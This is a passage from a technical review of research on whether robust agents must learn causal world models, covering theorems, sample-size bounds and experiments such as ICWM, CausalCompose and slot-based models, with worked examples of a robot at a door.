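- **Nearly optimal agents.** If its regret never exceeds δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to δ, though weak links may be missing from the graph.
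- **The converse.** A correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the optimal policy under any known shift. A model with small errors is enough for a regret proportional to those errors.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the reward fluctuates but not its average.

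The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose the robot can't see the lock. An observer knows what each action is worth at locked and unlocked doors, but doesn't know p, the usual daytime share of unlocked doors. The observer tells the robot that it is day, and that somebody has left each door alone with probability q and locked it otherwise. A push is then worth 0.9 × q × p. The observer varies q and finds that the robot switches between pushing and calling at q = 5/6. At that point both actions are worth 0.6, so p = 0.6 / (0.9 × 5/6) = 0.8.

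At night, the robot would call at every value of q, so the observer says that somebody has unlocked the doors, instead of locking them, with probability 1 − q. The robot now switches at q = 5/12, which gives a share of 0.2. The two shares differ although the observer changed only the hour. The observer can therefore infer, without inspecting any locks, that the hour influences the lock, and adds an arrow from the hour to the lock in the graph.

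If the robot is allowed a regret of up to 0.03, it can switch anywhere from q = 0.79 to q = 0.875 by day, and the observer's estimate of p can be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. With a regret of up to 0.06, the estimate can be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. In either case, an influence that changed the share from 0.80 to 0.82 would be too weak to detect. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated random environments, each with two hidden variables.

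The theorems imply that a method can produce good policies for all these shifts only if its training data determine the causal model. The two buildings described earlier produce the same logs, although pushes open the doors in one and timers open them in the other. No method trained on those logs alone can therefore produce policies that work well under every shift in both buildings. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to cope with new settings implicitly requires causal discovery.

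The theorems recover a single causal model that includes the lock as a variable. Its probabilities determine the local graph for each context, so the theorems do not show that an agent needs a separate graph for each one. An ordinary network that has learned the same probabilities also satisfies the theorems.

They also don't show that the agent contains a causal model in any recognisable form. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that an outsider reconstructs the model from the agent's behaviour, and that the agent may not use anything like it internally. It compares this to economists deriving a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't prove that the person calculates with one.

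The required set of shifts is also very large, covering every environment variable that affects the reward, including those the agent can't observe. An agent that copes with a few familiar shifts may know much less. But the set leaves out changes that add new variables, such as adding a keypad, so neither direction of the result covers them.

### Actions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable that in turn affects the reward. The robot's single push fits this assumption only if we count the reward as a direct result of the push and the state of the door beforehand. If a push can jam the lock or take the robot into a corridor where it has to act again, the assumption fails. According to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), the assumption restricts the result to a very limited set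 of tasks. Richens and Everitt expected the proofs to work without it.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) confirms that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even if their actions change the environment. The paper also gives conditions under which one such agent is enough to recover the full model and derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

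Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), shows what the extension can require. As in the original proof, the algorithm looks for switching points. In one example, a switch at 5/7 reveals a probability of 0.7. But the agent has to be optimal under every shift. The user also has to know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities, so for a robot at a door, the user would already need to know what a push does.

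The version for sequences of actions requires less prior knowledge, because the user only needs to know about effects within the same time step. It treats the previous action as one more variable with a known rule for choosing it, so the algorithm can learn how that action affects the next state. For example, if a push at one moment moves the door at the next, the algorithm can discover the link from push to door.

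That version assumes that the rules don't change over time. In the workshop paper's farm example, irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but makes almost no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already wet. If the algorithm were applied to two days in the rainy season, its output would indicate that irrigation doesn't affect moisture at all. The paper suggests adding the date to the state or repeating the procedure for each period. Both fixes require an agent that is optimal in every season and a user who knows that the seasons matter.

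The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations of values. In the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says that the algorithm mainly serves a theoretical purpose and that a scalable version doesn't exist yet.

### Shifts that nobody announces

Richens and Everitt prove their theorems for an agent that always knows which shift has occurred. They argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that has low regret without being told which shift has occurred must therefore have learned a causal model too.

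The converse doesn't carry over in this way. Suppose the robot has a perfect causal model and one attempt at one door, but doesn't know whether it is day or night and can't see the lock. Always pushing has a regret of 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 at night, and always calling has a regret of 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12 by day. The best compromise is to push with 22% probability, which has an expected regret of 0.093 in both cases. A better causal model can't reduce this regret, because the robot still wouldn't know the hour. To do better, it needs evidence about its surroundings and a way to use that evidence, such as the belief over possible domains that Ceriscioli and Mohan describe in their work on planning.

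Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to infer the domain from their own experience. Suppose that two domains require different actions in the same visible state. They prove that an agent which is nearly optimal in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. The distance between the two distributions of memories is at least

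1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = regret / (chance of reaching the state × discount × cost of a wrong action).

A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The discount is how much less a later reward counts. If the agent always reaches the state, later rewards count almost fully, a wrong action loses 0.2, and the agent's regret is 0.02, then each η is about 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

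The test environment is a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is given the direction of its goal, up or down, but in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" commands are swapped. Choosing a direction at random would succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees the last few states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% |
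| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, told the domain | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than chance because contradictory training signals kept it from settling on a direction. Missing information probably doesn't explain why the recurrent networks fell short, since telling one of them the domain didn't raise its success rate above 78%.

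When the agents first reached the fork, a classifier could not identify the domain from any agent's internal state. After they had tried one arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the three agents that had memory but weren't told the domain. The theorem measures regret against an agent that knows the domain. If nothing before the fork reveals the domain, no agent can meet that standard on the first visit, so the theorem is informative only about agents that have had a chance to learn the domain.

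Related results assume less about the agent but guarantee less. An agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment must have learned how its actions change the state. But according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), it doesn't need to know the causal links between variables within a single time step, and it would need to know these to adapt to changes in the environment.

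In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes that regret is low on average rather than in every case, and extends the argument to agents that can't see the full state. The proof treats each task as a bet between two outcomes, such as "at most five of the next ten pushes will work" and "more than five will". An agent that loses at most 5% of the best possible success rate can pick the less likely outcome no more than about 6% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10, but up to 28% of the time when they are 55 to 45. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to distinguish situations that matter clearly to its tasks, but we can infer little about what it has learned from near ties.

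Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its tasks never test. For example, a robot can have almost no regret in a thousand buildings without keypads, but that gives no reason to expect it to treat a door with a keypad differently from other doors.

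## Whether robustness comes from the causal graph or from more varied data

A robot that has tried many doors under many conditions has collected varied data, which also make the causal graph easier to find. If the robot then copes well in a new building, the reason could be either the graph or the variety of the data.

If robustness comes from the causal graph, the graph helps by keeping irrelevant inputs out of each prediction, so unfamiliar values of those inputs do no harm. Among models trained on the same data, those with an accurate graph should then outperform those without one. If robustness comes from more varied data, the model predicts well because its training included the actions and situations that matter in the new environment, and a model without a graph should gain just as much from that data.

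Models with accurate causal graphs will usually predict well under either explanation, because varied data improve both the graph and the predictor. A correlation between graph accuracy and prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the graph makes a model robust. A proper test has to change either the graph or the data while keeping the other the same.

### How random actions break confounding

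*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) controls the variety of the data with a single number, σ. At each step, a demonstrator picks a random action with probability σ and otherwise follows its usual policy.

The demonstrators are teams of agents whose shared plans were not recorded. Suppose a heavy door opens only if robots A and B push it together, and they plan to push half the time and wait the other half. In the records, the door opens whenever A pushes. But if someone else makes A push regardless of the plan, B pushes only half the time, so P(open | do(A pushes)) is 0.5.

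Ghosh proves that a model can get the right figure by averaging over what the other agents do:

P(next state | do(a), history) = Σ P(next state | a, b, history) × P(b | history),

where a is one agent's action, b is the combined action of the others, and the sum is over all values of b. For the heavy door, this gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The 0 is the chance that the door opens when A pushes alone, which never happens in pure demonstrations. If each robot drops the plan with probability σ = 0.2 and tosses a coin instead, A pushes alone in 9% of the records, and the model can learn the 0.

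The proof assumes that the hidden plan affects the next state only through recorded actions. An unrecorded lock breaks this assumption because it affects the door directly. Suppose 80% of the doors are unlocked, and the caretaker acts at random with probability σ and otherwise pushes only unlocked doors. A model without the lock state as an input then estimates the chance that a push works at 0.90 for σ = 0, 0.88 for σ = 0.2 and 0.83 for σ = 0.5. It reaches the correct 0.72 only at σ = 1.

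Better records would solve this at a lower σ. If they mark which pushes were random, the model can use only those. If they show whether each door was locked, a few random pushes at locked doors are enough, as with the caretaker who makes mistakes.

Ghosh also derives a bound on the model's error. With N recorded transitions, the largest error in the predicted probabilities is, with high probability, at most

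J / √(Nσ) + ε,

where J depends on the numbers of states and actions, and ε covers the network's own shortcomings. Doubling σ lowers the bound as much as doubling the data, because either one doubles the guaranteed number of examples of a rare action. The accuracy of the causal graph doesn't appear in the formula. The bound also assumes that the training data reach every state and that the whole team randomises at once. If two agents randomise separately, the rarest combinations of actions occur in proportion to σ² instead of σ.

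### A model without a graph shows the same pattern

The experiments use three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, two to four agents must reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one must wait in a recess. Each task has one version with full observations and another with partial or noisy ones.

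The causal discovery algorithm PCMCI+ produces a graph for each dataset. Five of the six kinds of model use this graph as a soft mask, which multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the evidence for its links. ICWM is the main model of these five. The sixth, AWM, gets no graph. In the hardest test, the agents follow an adversarial policy very unlike the demonstrations.

As σ grew, the graphs became more accurate in every task. Predictions under the adversarial policy also improved, by up to a factor of about 100 in Navigation. To find out whether the graphs caused this improvement, Ghosh compared 1,240 trained models on 295 datasets. Ghosh looked for correlations within groups of similar runs, because the tasks differ so much in their number of variables and typical error that pooling all the runs would be misleading.

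Within these groups, models with more accurate graphs predicted better under the adversarial policy, with a correlation of 0.59 between graph error and prediction error. But the correlation was 0.69 for AWM, which never received the graph. Its predictions can't depend on the graph, so something else must have improved both graph accuracy and prediction. The likely cause is σ, which had a correlation of −0.75 with graph error and −0.48 with prediction error. With σ held fixed, the correlation between the two errors was −0.01.

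Some details of this analysis are unclear. The groups are described as having constant σ, but then holding σ fixed would change nothing. If all the published correlations came from the same runs, the standard formula for controlling for σ would give a correlation of about 0.40. The correlations presumably come from different groupings.

The direct comparison is more convincing because it avoids these correlations. ICWM and two of the other models with a graph had no significant advantage over AWM when trained on the same data, and a version of ICWM with memory did worse.

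This is evidence against one use of a graph. Ghosh's mask has a single number per input, which applies to every prediction, whereas CDL, described earlier, can use the clock to predict one variable and ignore it for another. In Two-Door, the mask left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open at every value of σ, so the masked model was nearly dense. The mask is also the same in all contexts, so the experiment doesn't test whether a separate graph for each context would help.

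### Where the graph did help

Ghosh then ran the trained models in altered layouts without retraining them. The table compares ICWM's and AWM's errors in predicting the agents' own states in Two-Door under partial observation. A ratio below 1 means the mask helped.

| Change | What it alters | ICWM's error divided by AWM's |
|---|---|---|
| Room stretched | Range of positions | 0.88 |
| Agents that step into a wall reappear on the opposite side | Rule of movement | 1.03 |
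| Blue door open and red door closed | Values of the door variables | 0.007 |

In the stretched room, the ratio was 0.53 in the area the training data covered. But with full observation, the mask made predictions worse there, probably because it removed useful information.

The large effect in the last row has the same cause as FCDL's advantage in the Chemical test. The training data never paired an open blue door with a closed red one, and neither model predicted the doors correctly. AWM's errors spread to its predictions for the agents, whereas ICWM's mask kept the door values out of those predictions. This protection also depended on the data, as the ratio was 0.18 for models trained at σ = 0.01 and 0.001 for those trained at σ = 0.5.

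A mask determines which inputs a model uses but not how it uses them, so it doesn't help when the rule of movement changes. The test of that change was mild, though. Neither model could have known the new rule, yet both models' errors stayed close to those in the original room, presumably because agents seldom stepped into walls.

A preliminary study of tic-tac-toe offers more support for the causal graph. After training on a million games, models that used the true graph predicted unfamiliar positions better than models without a graph.

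An inaccurate graph can do harm. Corrupting the mask raised the median error in all six groups of environments, by factors of 1.16 to 17.9, and most at high σ. The intact mask generally performed about as well as no mask, so using a badly corrupted mask is worse than using no mask.

More varied actions also have limits, because random actions in one room don't replace data from another. In layouts that rearranged the space, error rose to 1.9 times its level in the original layout for models trained at σ = 0.01, and to 5.3 times for models trained at σ = 0.99. This happened with and without a graph. Part of the larger increase at high σ may come from those models' lower error in the original layout. Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn from, especially in Giveway. Ghosh advises against using uniformly random actions outside simulation without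 a separate safety layer.

### CausalCompose: links between software systems

Song and Cai, whose theorems describe the bias that a hidden confounder causes, also built a system to reduce it, CausalCompose. It treats each software system that the language-model agent operates as a "module" and works as follows:

1. Each module records its own state, the actions taken in it and any events that other modules can detect.
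2. CausalCompose searches these records for changes in one module that repeatedly follow an action in another, with a consistent direction and delay. It adds a causal link for each such pair.
3. To predict the effect of an action, it applies the model of the module where the action takes place. It then passes the result along the links to the models of other modules.
4. It can also check actions that the language model proposes. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the agent has to revise the action. After each action, the system compares the outcome with its prediction.

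The second step treats the agent's ordinary actions as interventions. This is safe only if the model has the information the agent used to choose them. Suppose a customer's complaint leads the agent to refund a payment and also leads the warehouse to send a new parcel. Parcels will then regularly follow refunds, and a model that doesn't see the complaint could wrongly infer that the refunds cause them. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose this error, but refunds issued at random times would.

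The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed with different world models. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The sequence model learns from observed sequences and has no causal graph.

| Benchmark | No world model | Sequence model | True causal graph | CausalCompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 41.79 | 37.31 | 42.54 | 49.55 |
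| τ-bench, retail | 38.10 | 33.33 | 52.38 | 54.86 |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.19 | 33.33 | 23.81 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose did best on all three, ahead even of agents with the true graph, so the graph can't be the whole explanation. Agents with the true graph also completed fewer airline tasks than agents with the sequence model, and in ALFWorld they completed one more task out of 134 than agents with no world model.

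How the agent receives the information seems to matter at least as much. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75%. With a graph learned from data, the same change raised it from 45% to 60%. The "FCC (Full Prompt)" variant came within 0.6 points of CausalCompose on both retail and airline tasks. Without a "constraint verb", it scored about 6 points lower on retail tasks and 11 points lower on airline tasks.

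Gains on two other benchmarks were small. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the score rose only from 14.80 with the sequence model to 17.67, but the agent needed 42% fewer calls to the language model. On API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, the score rose from 3.61% to 4.64% with a learned graph and to 5.67% with the true graph.

Many of the τ-bench scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some comparisons used as few as 21 tasks. One task would then change a score by 4.8 points, more than CausalCompose's lead over the true graph in retail. Song and Cai themselves advise against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

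In one of their synthetic tests, better records partly replaced causal knowledge. As the recorded action revealed more about the hidden confounder, the mean squared error advantage of a model with the true graph over the sequence model fell from 0.254 to 0.132.

### How many trials it takes to find every link

Song and Cai also calculate how much evidence CausalCompose needs. In each trial, the relevant intervention occurs with probability q. If it occurs, the system detects the response with probability r. In the theorem, one detected response is enough to keep a link, so the system misses a real link only if all N trials fail. The probability of this is (1 − qr)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Nqr). For L real links, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most L × e^(−Nqr), and it stays below a chosen risk δ if

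N ≥ ln(L/δ) / (qr).

Suppose there are 10 links, the acceptable risk is 5%, the intervention occurs in 20% of trials, and the system detects half of the responses. Then N must be at least ln(200) / 0.1, or 53 trials for each link. With 100 links, 77 trials for each are enough. Rare interventions increase N more. If the intervention occurs in only 2% of trials, the system needs 530 trials for each of the original 10 links.

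Hidden contexts have a similar effect because they lower r. If a button opens a door only when the door is unlocked, and the door is locked 90% of the time, r falls from 50% to 5% and the number of trials needed again rises to 530. Even 530 trials may not be enough, because the theorem assumes that trials are independent. If the same door stays locked for all of them, they provide no evidence about the link between the button and the door.

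The bound covers missed links but not false ones. Suppose an unrelated change looks like a response in 1% of trials. Over 53 trials, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 1 − 0.99⁵³, or 41%, and over 530 trials it is more than 99%. Ten modules form 90 ordered pairs. If 10 of these have real links, the theorem's rule would add false links to about 33 of the other 80 after 53 trials, and to nearly all of them after 530.

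CausalCompose's checks on direction and delay should remove many of these false links, but the theorem doesn't include the checks, so it doesn't guarantee that the system avoids false links. In one test with 140 recorded runs, the final graph had no missing or false links (an F1 score of 1).

### Whether accurate models make good decisions

The daytime door showed that a robot can choose well even when its model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a small error can also lead it to choose badly. If the model predicts a 0.62 chance that a push works and the true chance is 0.58, the robot pushes, although calling for help, worth 0.6, would be better.

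In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) examined whether the accuracy of an agent's causal graph is related to the reward it earns. Their agent learned to balance a pole on a cart and was also tested with a longer, heavier pole. It learned a causal graph of the task and used it to simulate short sequences of actions. Over ten training runs, the graph's F1 score averaged 0.59 but was unrelated to the agent's gain over a comparison agent without the causal planner (r = −0.15). Prediction error correlated positively with the gain (r = 0.71), so runs with worse predictions tended to gain more.

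The test is weak, however, because the planner's advice could never change an action. CausalNav follows the advice only when it matches the action the agent would have taken anyway. The differences in reward must therefore have another cause, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them to CausalNav having three networks while the comparison agent had one. The result doesn't show whether an accurate graph would help an agent that acts on it.

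On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, a development version that gave the planner more influence scored 54 points lower than the ordinary controller, and 34 points lower with a heavier and longer pendulum. The model may not have caused the lower scores, because the planner could choose only among three simple patterns for each first action. The final version switches the planner off for this task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a check on the model's prediction error, but their system also switches the planner off whenever a task has more than two actions, and they trained no transition model for the pendulum in the final runs.

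*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because its agents choose actions through rollouts of a learned model. It is an open-source platform for comparing world models under controlled changes. In its Push-T task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Maes and colleagues examined 256 trajectories in each of four conditions, ranging from the expert's training data to random behaviour with changed colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error increased under the larger shifts. Within each condition, however, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so the error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work.

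They also changed one property at a time. These are the percentages of successful plans for three models, none of which uses an explicit causal graph:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

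A new colour doesn't change what a push does, yet it caused most plans with LeWM and PLDM to fail. As in the Chemical test, the models depended on irrelevant information. A causal graph could remove this information only if colour were a separate variable, which it isn't in an image.

### When the model has to find its variables in images

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal graph to models that learn from images. They train an ordinary world model, freeze it, and then train the plug-in, which arranges the model's internal variables in a causal graph without loops. Finally, they retrain the part that predicts the next state, using a mixture of the original variables and the plug-in's version of them.

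The test changes a variable in the simulator, such as an object's position, and simulates what happens next. The model has to pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. With three bodies that attract one another by gravity, the plug-in roughly doubled the share of correct first choices, with an average relative gain of 102.5% over eight models. For one model, the share rose from 11% to 41%.

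The graph may not be responsible for all of this gain. Where the simulator's true state is available, the plug-in also uses it in training to tie the internal variables to physical quantities such as position. Adding the plug-in therefore changes the graph, the information in the training data and the amount of training at the same time. The proof that the graph is identifiable also relies on the true states, because it assumes that they fix the meaning of every internal variable. Since the graph has no loops, it can't represent bodies pulling on each other, so the prediction network has to learn at least part of this.

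Another approach is to divide the image into objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna et al., 2026) studies models that describe a scene with "slots", lists of numbers that should each represent one object. An earlier model of this type, C-JEPA, hides some slots during training and predicts them from the rest, which is meant to teach it how objects affect one another.

On Push-T, good slots made this causal training unnecessary. With slots that split objects or mixed them with the background, 74.7% of plans succeeded. Hiding slots and adding readings of the agent's own position raised this to 85.3%. With cleaner slots, a model that used neither change reached 84.7%. Without the position readings, hiding slots lowered success for both kinds of slots. When only slot quality varied, its correlation with planning success was 0.96, although the gains levelled off once the slots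 were good.

Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their slot model with DINO-WM, which divides the image into patches, and LeWM, which compresses it into a single list of numbers. When objects changed colour, the slot model kept most of its success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM failed on most tasks. The slot model and DINO-WM both use features from networks pretrained on large collections of other images, while LeWM learns only from recordings of the task. This suggests that robustness to changed appearance comes mainly from pretraining on more varied data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because LeWM also represents the image differently from the other two.

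On Push-T, all three models failed when objects changed shape. Pretrained features can help a model treat a red block and a blue block alike, but they don't enable it to predict how a block with a different shape will turn when pushed.

### Which comparisons keep the data the same

| Comparison | Same training data? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| ICWM and AWM | Yes | Mainly the mask |
| Intact and corrupted masks | Yes | Nothing |
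| Good slots with and without hiding | Yes | Nothing |
| Slot model, DINO-WM and LeWM | Same task data, but LeWM has no pretrained features | How they represent an image |
| With and without the CausalVAE plug-in | Same images, but the plug-in also uses true states | Amount of training |
| CausalNav and the comparison agents | Same amount, but each agent collects its own | Size of the network |
| CausalCompose and the sequence model | Not clearly | Checks on proposed actions |

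When trained on the same data, a model with a global causal graph has no general advantage over a model without one, but the graph can help greatly when an irrelevant variable takes an unfamiliar value. Local graphs can help in the same way, as when FCDL outperformed CDL in the Chemical test. More random actions could not have closed this gap because no action in that environment produces the corrupted values used in the test. Training on deliberately corrupted inputs might close it, but that would require knowing which inputs are irrelevant in each context, which is what a local causal graph specifies.

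A graph can't replace missing actions, however, such as the pushes at locked doors that the caretaker's logs lack.

The most useful experiment for hidden contexts would vary σ and compare a separate graph for each context, a global graph and no graph on the same data. Ghosh runs this experiment only for global graphs. The Meta-Causal Graph's ablations gave mixed results and don't vary σ.
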